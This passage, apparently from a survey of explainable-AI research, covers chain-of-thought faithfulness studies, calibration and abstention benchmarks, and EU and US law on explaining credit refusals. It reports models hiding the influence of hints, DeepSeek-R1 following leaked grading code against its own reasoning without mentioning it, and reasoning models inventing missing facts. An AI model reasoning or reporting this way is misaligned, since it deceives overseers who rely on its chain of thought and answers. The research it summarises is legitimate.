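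All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was correct, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference came from the study's design, which counted a correct hint only if the model had first got the question wrong. Models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. After the researchers removed every question that a model ever answered correctly without help, the difference was still 19 points.

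These hints were all in the prompt, but a model working as an agent also reads emails and files that it retrieves with software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and asked for a view on issues such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The information appeared in identical words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. A chain of thought counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not if it just mentioned the user's politics.

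Among answers that matched the preference, every model stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. For a lender, a manager's opinion is therefore a greater concern when the model retrieves it from an email than when someone types it into the application.

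Planted hints are artificial, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for problems without using them. One was the illogical shortcut, where a model uses a clearly invalid step to reach its answer and presents the step as sound. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own work in a separate session, it flagged all 13 questions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. These results therefore don't clearly show that it could tell when its reasoning was bad.

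### Who decides what counts as acknowledging a hint?

Young's faithfulness rate for DeepSeek-R1 was nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime, but the rate also depends on the judge. Researchers usually have another language model judge the chains of thought, because reading thousands of them by hand would take too long. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the Redwood experiment also found R1 much more faithful than Chen and colleagues had. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure.

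One of the disputed transcripts shows why judges disagree. R1 was asked what a doctor should do about an 87-year-old patient who understands her condition and refuses insulin. Its reasoning repeatedly concluded that the doctor should respect her refusal (option C), but it also kept returning to leaked grading code that gave the answer as B, seeking a court order for a guardian. The reasoning ended with C, but R1 answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because it discussed the code and the answer then switched to match the code. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because it had argued for C.

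Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a single faithfulness rate isn't an objective property of a model. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single percentage when they use the same hints and the same judge, although changing the judge can also change some of the rankings.

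Companies' own figures are also hard to compare. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both test faithfulness but run and report the tests differently, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

R1's visible response to the insulin question was worse than its reasoning. R1 argued for appointing a guardian, partly to protect the medical team from liability, although it had considered and dismissed that argument in its reasoning. The response also didn't mention the code. Such omissions are common. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer of one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint in either its reasoning or its visible answer. Someone who read only the visible answer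 would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases. If the lender wants to know why its model refused someone, it should keep the reasoning as well as the letter.

### Omitting a hint without lying

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still describe steps the model actually took. Suppose the branch manager's note makes the model give more weight to the applicant's debts, and the model refuses the application because of them. A chain of thought that discusses only the debts would be correct but incomplete, in Nauta and colleagues' terms.

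*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) gives causal evidence that hints can change an answer by way of the chain of thought even when the text never mentions them. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought passed other tests of faithfulness. Length limits may also explain some omissions, because allowing models to generate more text raised the share of hints they mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings.

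This is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but it wouldn't reassure the applicant, who would have got the loan without the note.

### Tasks that a model can't do in its head

A model can follow a hint like "The answer is B" without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested hints that take work to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave a model maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, each with a hint, some of them quite indirect. One hint was an email exchange saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the hint.

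METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without a chain of thought, and found 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to work out that way. In only three of these did the model plausibly neither show its main steps nor mention the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint test, since a chain of thought that claimed the numbers came from a dream would pass if it then worked through the sum correctly. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, models often failed to do so, even on hard clues.

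METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. At those rates, if only 1% of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would flag about 99 runs correctly and 376 wrongly. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and concedes that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

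The result makes sense because a model that needs to write something down to solve a problem will usually leave evidence of how it solved it. The result is less reassuring for loan decisions, because a language model can read an application and refuse it without writing out any steps, so the text it produces need not give the real reason.

### Predicting the next answer

Researchers can test the explanations a model writes after its answers by checking whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. This is the counterfactual simulation test described earlier, usually with a second language model in place of the human participant.

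Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real records about subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. A model judged one case and explained its answer. A predictor then guessed how the model would judge a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Some cases are easy to predict anyway, so Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

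gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%, but they could have helped much more. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, which limits how predictable they can be. Even with that limit, the gain for Qwen3-32B could have been about 78%, but it was 36%.

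Explanations were most helpful on diabetes, with an average gain of 43%, and least helpful on moral dilemmas, with 6%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. Explanations misled every predictor in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates.

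The predictors were all language models, so these results don't show that people would benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

A gain of 37% isn't much for a refused applicant to rely on. The lender can do better by changing the application and rerunning the model, several times if its answers vary. The explanation is still useful for choosing which changes to try.

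### What the network computed

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with what its network did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

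The model didn't use the schoolbook method to get 95, though that method does justify the answer. The method also correctly predicts the model's answer to every sum it gets right, so this explanation would pass a prediction test. The model had learned to add and had learned how people explain addition, but nothing in its training required the two to match. If it had written out the schoolbook steps before answering, those steps might have produced the answer.

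Tracing how a model does a sum takes a lot of expert work, and tracing why it gave someone bad advice is harder. Several tools are meant to make this easier by translating a network's internal activity into words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *Would this change your answer?* They first collected examples of strange behaviour from models' ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to look for the causes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum, which took a "max" and a "min". It gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

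An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. However, the tools only read the network's activity, and the experiment didn't test methods that change it, such as activation patching.

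### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's explanations match its behaviour, developers could add training that does. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and trained them to answer questions such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your answer change?" They had already tested each edit, so they knew the right answers. The training also helped on kinds of conversation it hadn't included, and on hint tests. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider.

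Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. It raised the larger of two models' accuracy in attributing its answers to hints from 59% to 68%, but it didn't help the smaller one. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This would be a problem in a refusal letter, because the applicant would have little reason to doubt such an explanation.

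Higher scores on hint tests can also make a model seem more improved than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that raised scores by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions.

### Can a model observe itself?

A model can correctly predict its own behaviour without introspecting. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with words chosen at random from a list of 50. Without further training, the model became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to associate a prompt with a word, so it also produced that word when asked about the prompt.

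Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with explanations of the same answers by models from different families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. A model's own explanations improved prediction by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the other models' explanations did, depending on the model family. In a stricter comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on identical data about one of them. The other model learned to predict that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

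Both results could be right. A model that tends to weigh age heavily will probably also tend to mention age when it explains a decision, even without observing anything inside itself. An outsider starts without those tendencies but can learn them from enough examples, which would remove the model's advantage. Or larger models may have some privileged access that small ones lack. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it found privileged access in hint tests.

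Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He inserted the pattern of activity associated with a concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The concept appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model couldn't have got it from the conversation. Later work by Lederman and Mahowald, cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), describes this ability as "content-agnostic", meaning that a model may detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. Explaining a refusal to an applicant would be harder, because the model would have to identify which of its many ordinary internal states led to the refusal.

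## How can we measure whether a system knows its limits?

A system that can't explain its decisions accurately might still identify which decisions it shouldn't make. NIST's fourth principle requires systems to do this, but Phillips and colleagues left the principle out of their 2021 review of evaluation methods because they knew of little work on it.

Bird-identification software can reach its limits in two ways, which need different tests. A picture of an apple is outside its domain, while a blurred picture of a bird is inside it but should get a low confidence score. Confidence scores alone won't reliably detect the apple, because a classifier trained only on birds may label it a robin with high confidence because it is red.

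### Does 90% mean 90%?

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

Expected calibration error measures how far a system falls short of this. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

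error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Someone who accepted all the 90% answers would expect 10 mistakes and get 30.

The measured error depends on how the tester groups the answers. If 80 of the answers given with 60% confidence had been right, the error would be 0.20. But a tester who put all 200 answers in one group would find average confidence and accuracy both at 75%, and report an error of zero.

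A calibrated system can also be useless. About 84% of the applicants in the fairness example would repay, so a lender that predicted an 84% chance of repayment for every applicant would have no calibration error, but it could not tell applicants apart.

Training can make a language model overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less so afterwards. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that training on preferences between responses raised overconfidence by an average of 9 percentage points in four open models, while accuracy barely changed. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single number removed most of the difference. The training seems to have inflated the models' confidence without making it much worse at separating right answers from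 wrong ones.

### Answering only some questions

If a system can decline to answer, we can measure its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those answers. It is easy to improve either one by making the other worse, so to compare systems fairly, we can compare their error rates at the same coverage or plot error rate against coverage.

Moon did this with 12 versions of the four open models, which have 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model answered 500 short factual questions. Moon then asked it, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a measure of confidence. Moon calibrated this measure on questions with known answers, then kept only the answers whose confidence was above a threshold.

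| Confidence required | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 47% |
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The models' confidence was clearly informative, but requiring high accuracy left very few answers. The calibration also didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the models answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right.

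### Noticing an apple

Developers often handle unfamiliar inputs with a separate check that scores how much each input differs from the training data. They test the check on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, counting how many unfamiliar ones it catches and how many familiar ones it wrongly flags. A common summary is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, which would be 50% for a useless check.

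The lender could measure how far each applicant is from the average applicant by dividing the difference in each feature by the typical variation used earlier for counterfactuals (20 thousand for income, 0.1 for the debt ratio and 2.5 for years in the job).

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Debt ratio | Years in job | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refused applicant | 50 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.7 |
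| The same, with income mistyped | 50,000 | 0.4 | 2 | about 2,499 |
| Retired applicant | 45 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Worker who started last week | 45 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.75 |

The check easily catches the typing error, but no check on these three inputs can identify the retired applicant, because someone in a new job can have exactly the same numbers. The lender has to ask applicants whether they are retired.

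Good results also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose. Software that rejects every apple may still label a bat as a swift.

Questions about things that don't exist test a language model in a similar way. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that six models made something up in response to 33.4% of questions about what a nonexistent concept meant, but only 16.2% of questions about whether it existed. Models that declined more of these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so some of their caution was indiscriminate.

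### A guarantee and its assumption

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Suppose a developer wants the bird software's lists to include the right species at least 90% of the time. The developer runs the software on 99 labelled photographs that it didn't train on. Each photograph gets a score of 1 minus the probability the software gave to the true species, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8. For each new photograph, the software then lists every species it gives a probability of at least 0.2.

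A clear photograph might produce the list "robin", and a blurred one "crow, raven". A long list shows that the software is unsure.

The guarantee works because a new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking when it joins the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, for an error rate α that the developer chooses,

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

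This works even if the software's probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, but the new photograph and the 99 others must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source is enough to ensure this. A photograph of an apple breaks the assumption, and any list of species would be wrong for it.

A lender could use the same method to list "repay", "default" or both for each applicant, and refer applicants whose list contains both to a loan officer. But it has repayment records only for people it approved, who aren't exchangeable with everyone who applies. The guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of photographs show sparrows and 10% show owls, lists that include the correct bird for 95% of sparrows and 45% of owls still reach 90% overall.

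### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model's factual errors, such as wrong birthdays, begin when it first learns from text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers want high scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

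Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 4 right, and scores 64, despite making 36 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, answering pays if

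p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues give this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. Under this rule, the cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

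The algebra shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations this scoring causes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers are not always guesses, since models also repeat common misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a misconception would answer even at a confidence threshold of t = 0.9.

Models also have trouble following the rule. At t = 0.75, Moon's models declined 20% of questions. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The wording of the instruction mattered far more than the threshold. According to Moon, four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they would have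 scored better by declining everything.

Training on the rule might help. Moon trained one model with four different thresholds, and the model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93% of questions again.

### How often do models answer when they shouldn't?

Some questions can't be answered, however good the model is. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 of them in *AbstentionBench*, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some rest on a false premise or concern things nobody knows. Others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers also made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

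They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on maths. These two often expressed doubt in their chains of thought, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. A prompt describing when to decline helped, with little increase in needless refusals. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now well out of date.

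Newer results come from a test of factual knowledge that *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ all responses that weren't right

According to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, the best net score in November 2025 was 4.8 and the lowest hallucination rate was 28%. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, the highest of any model. It gets 79% of questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, because it gives wrong answers to about 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, so they nearly always decline or give a partial answer when they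 don't know something.

Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, but about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that got 40% of questions right and the same 12% wrong would have a hallucination rate of only 20%, although 23% of the answers it gave would be wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate.

The net score has its own bias. It takes off one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it also answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. This tendency could be fine for a quiz but bad for medical advice.

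Developers' own figures can be unstable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for its Astra model, then changed it to 2% three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates.

### The cost of declining

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. But such a program would be little help to most people.

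A model loses nothing by declining a question it would have answered wrongly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often. However, a model gives fewer right answers when it declines questions it could have answered. When Moon's models could write "I abstain", they gave about 6 right answers per 100 questions at t = 0.5, although they could have given about 47. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* suggests that when a model declines, it should at least tell people where to find the answer.

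### Telling people how sure the system is

A system can also answer and say how sure it is, or give a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30".

Stated confidence helps people decide which answers to check, if it is accurate. In the calibration example, 70 of the 200 answers were mistakes. Someone with time to check 100 answers would catch 40 mistakes by checking the 60% answers, barely more than the 35 expected from checking at random. If the 90% answers had been right 90% of the time, there would have been 50 mistakes in total, and checking the 60% answers would have caught 40 of them, compared with 25 from checking at random. Moon's models nearly always stated very high confidence, which gives users little help in choosing what to check.

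Bansal and colleagues' experiment showed that knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, but a refused applicant may be able to do more with that information. An applicant who scored 0.99 would benefit from knowing that the decision was close, because an extra 250 in income would have been enough for approval. The retired applicant needs to know that the lender didn't design the formula for retired people, so they can ask for a loan officer to decide instead.

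## When does the law require an explanation?

The retired applicant's right to have a loan officer reconsider the decision depends on where they live. EU law lets many people demand that a human reconsider a fully automated decision. US lending law gives no such right, but it requires lenders to state their reasons. In both places, disclosing facts about a system, explaining its decisions and avoiding discrimination are separate duties, so a lender can meet one while breaking another.

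### What the GDPR says

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated use of personal data, so it applies to the loan formula as much as to a neural network. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. If the lender automates the decision, both articles require it to say so and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles the applicant to the same information on request, including after a refusal.

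Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. A lender relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

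The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of such a decision and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes one camp as favouring a very limited "right to be informed" and the other as favouring a full right to explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, writing with Luciano Floridi in 2017, were in the first camp. They argued, among other things, that a lender owes the information in Article 13 before it has decided anything, so that information can describe only how the system works in general, and that Article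 15 uses the same words. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) cites Malgieri and Comandé for the opposing view that the GDPR does contain a right to explanation, or "legibility".

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

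An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't meaningful information, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already done enough. The customer went to a court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

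The Court of Justice relied partly on the wording. The English text refers to the "logic" of a decision, while the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish one a word for "principles". The Court concluded that the information had to cover both the procedure and the principles. It gave more weight to the purpose of Article 15. People can't effectively contest a decision under Article 22 if they don't understand the reasons for it. The Court therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result.

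The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company has to explain its system even if it is complicated. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual form that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

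"With an income of 75, you would have been approved" nearly meets this standard, but the applicant must also be able to understand which of their data the lender used. A safer letter would name all three inputs and then give the counterfactual. The letter about missed car payments would fail, however reasonable it sounded, because the lender never applied that principle.

Explanations can also expose trade secrets. Three counterfactuals are enough to reconstruct the loan formula, so the lender might refuse to give them. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's secrets, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court might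 let the lender keep its weights secret but order it to provide one or two counterfactuals.

### What the judgment leaves open

The judgment establishes that the right exists and covers the individual result as well as the general method, but it leaves open how people can check an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the customer must be able to verify that the decision was based on the information she received. The Court of Justice replied that she could check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that the agency had to explain why its account didn't match the actual result. It neither adopted nor rejected the expert's proposal to give her other people's scores, though an authority or court could examine them for her.

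The right also depends on the decision being automated. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to deal with someone. A lender therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign off on an agency's score. If the officer seriously considers the score alongside other evidence, the applicant's right to an explanation is much less certain. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* calls it debatable how far Article 22 covers decisions that are largely but not solely automated.

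### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, could help that applicant. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so the Act probably doesn't apply if a manager chose the loan formula's weights by hand. If the lender instead buys a neural network from a software company, then under the Act, the company is the "provider" and the lender is the "deployer".

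Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the systems' output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The provider owes this duty to the lender, and the applicant may never see the instructions.

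Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), people such as loan applicants can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the deployer must have based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit assessment. The right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. However, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and both the GDPR and the EU's Consumer Credit Directive have their own explanation duties.

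The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed much of this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These sections include Article 13. They also include Article 26(11), which will require lenders to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

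Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates, so Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus doesn't settle whether anyone can use it yet. A lender could argue that nobody can, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could easily have postponed it.

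An amendment to Article 111 could limit the right for longer. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the amendment would let a lender start using a neural network in 2026, leave its design unchanged, and still owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 in 2028. For now, a refused applicant should rely on the GDPR if they can.

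### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US lenders have a more specific duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it. When they refuse credit, they must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the lender's minimum score isn't specific enough.

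The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons, and a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. This rules out the short credit history and the missed car payments. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose the lender gives two reasons, and the borderline applicant from the first worked example is typical of people who just qualified.

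| Comparison | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Debt ratio, years in job |
| Applicants who just qualified | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | Debt ratio, income |

Both letters would be lawful, although they might lead the applicant to try to improve different things. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of employment" without saying that two years was too short or that seven would have been enough. An applicant would learn less from this than from the counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested.

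When the refusal relies on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Phillips and colleagues cite this law and the GDPR's Article 13 among the laws that helped create demand for explainable AI.

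Neither US law exempts complicated models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, told lenders that they must still give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The CFPB issued a second circular in 2023, telling lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one.

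The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists them. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the agency as saying the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". Lenders have lost some detailed advice about complex models, but the laws and Regulation B still require them to give reasons. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

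### The separate ban on discrimination

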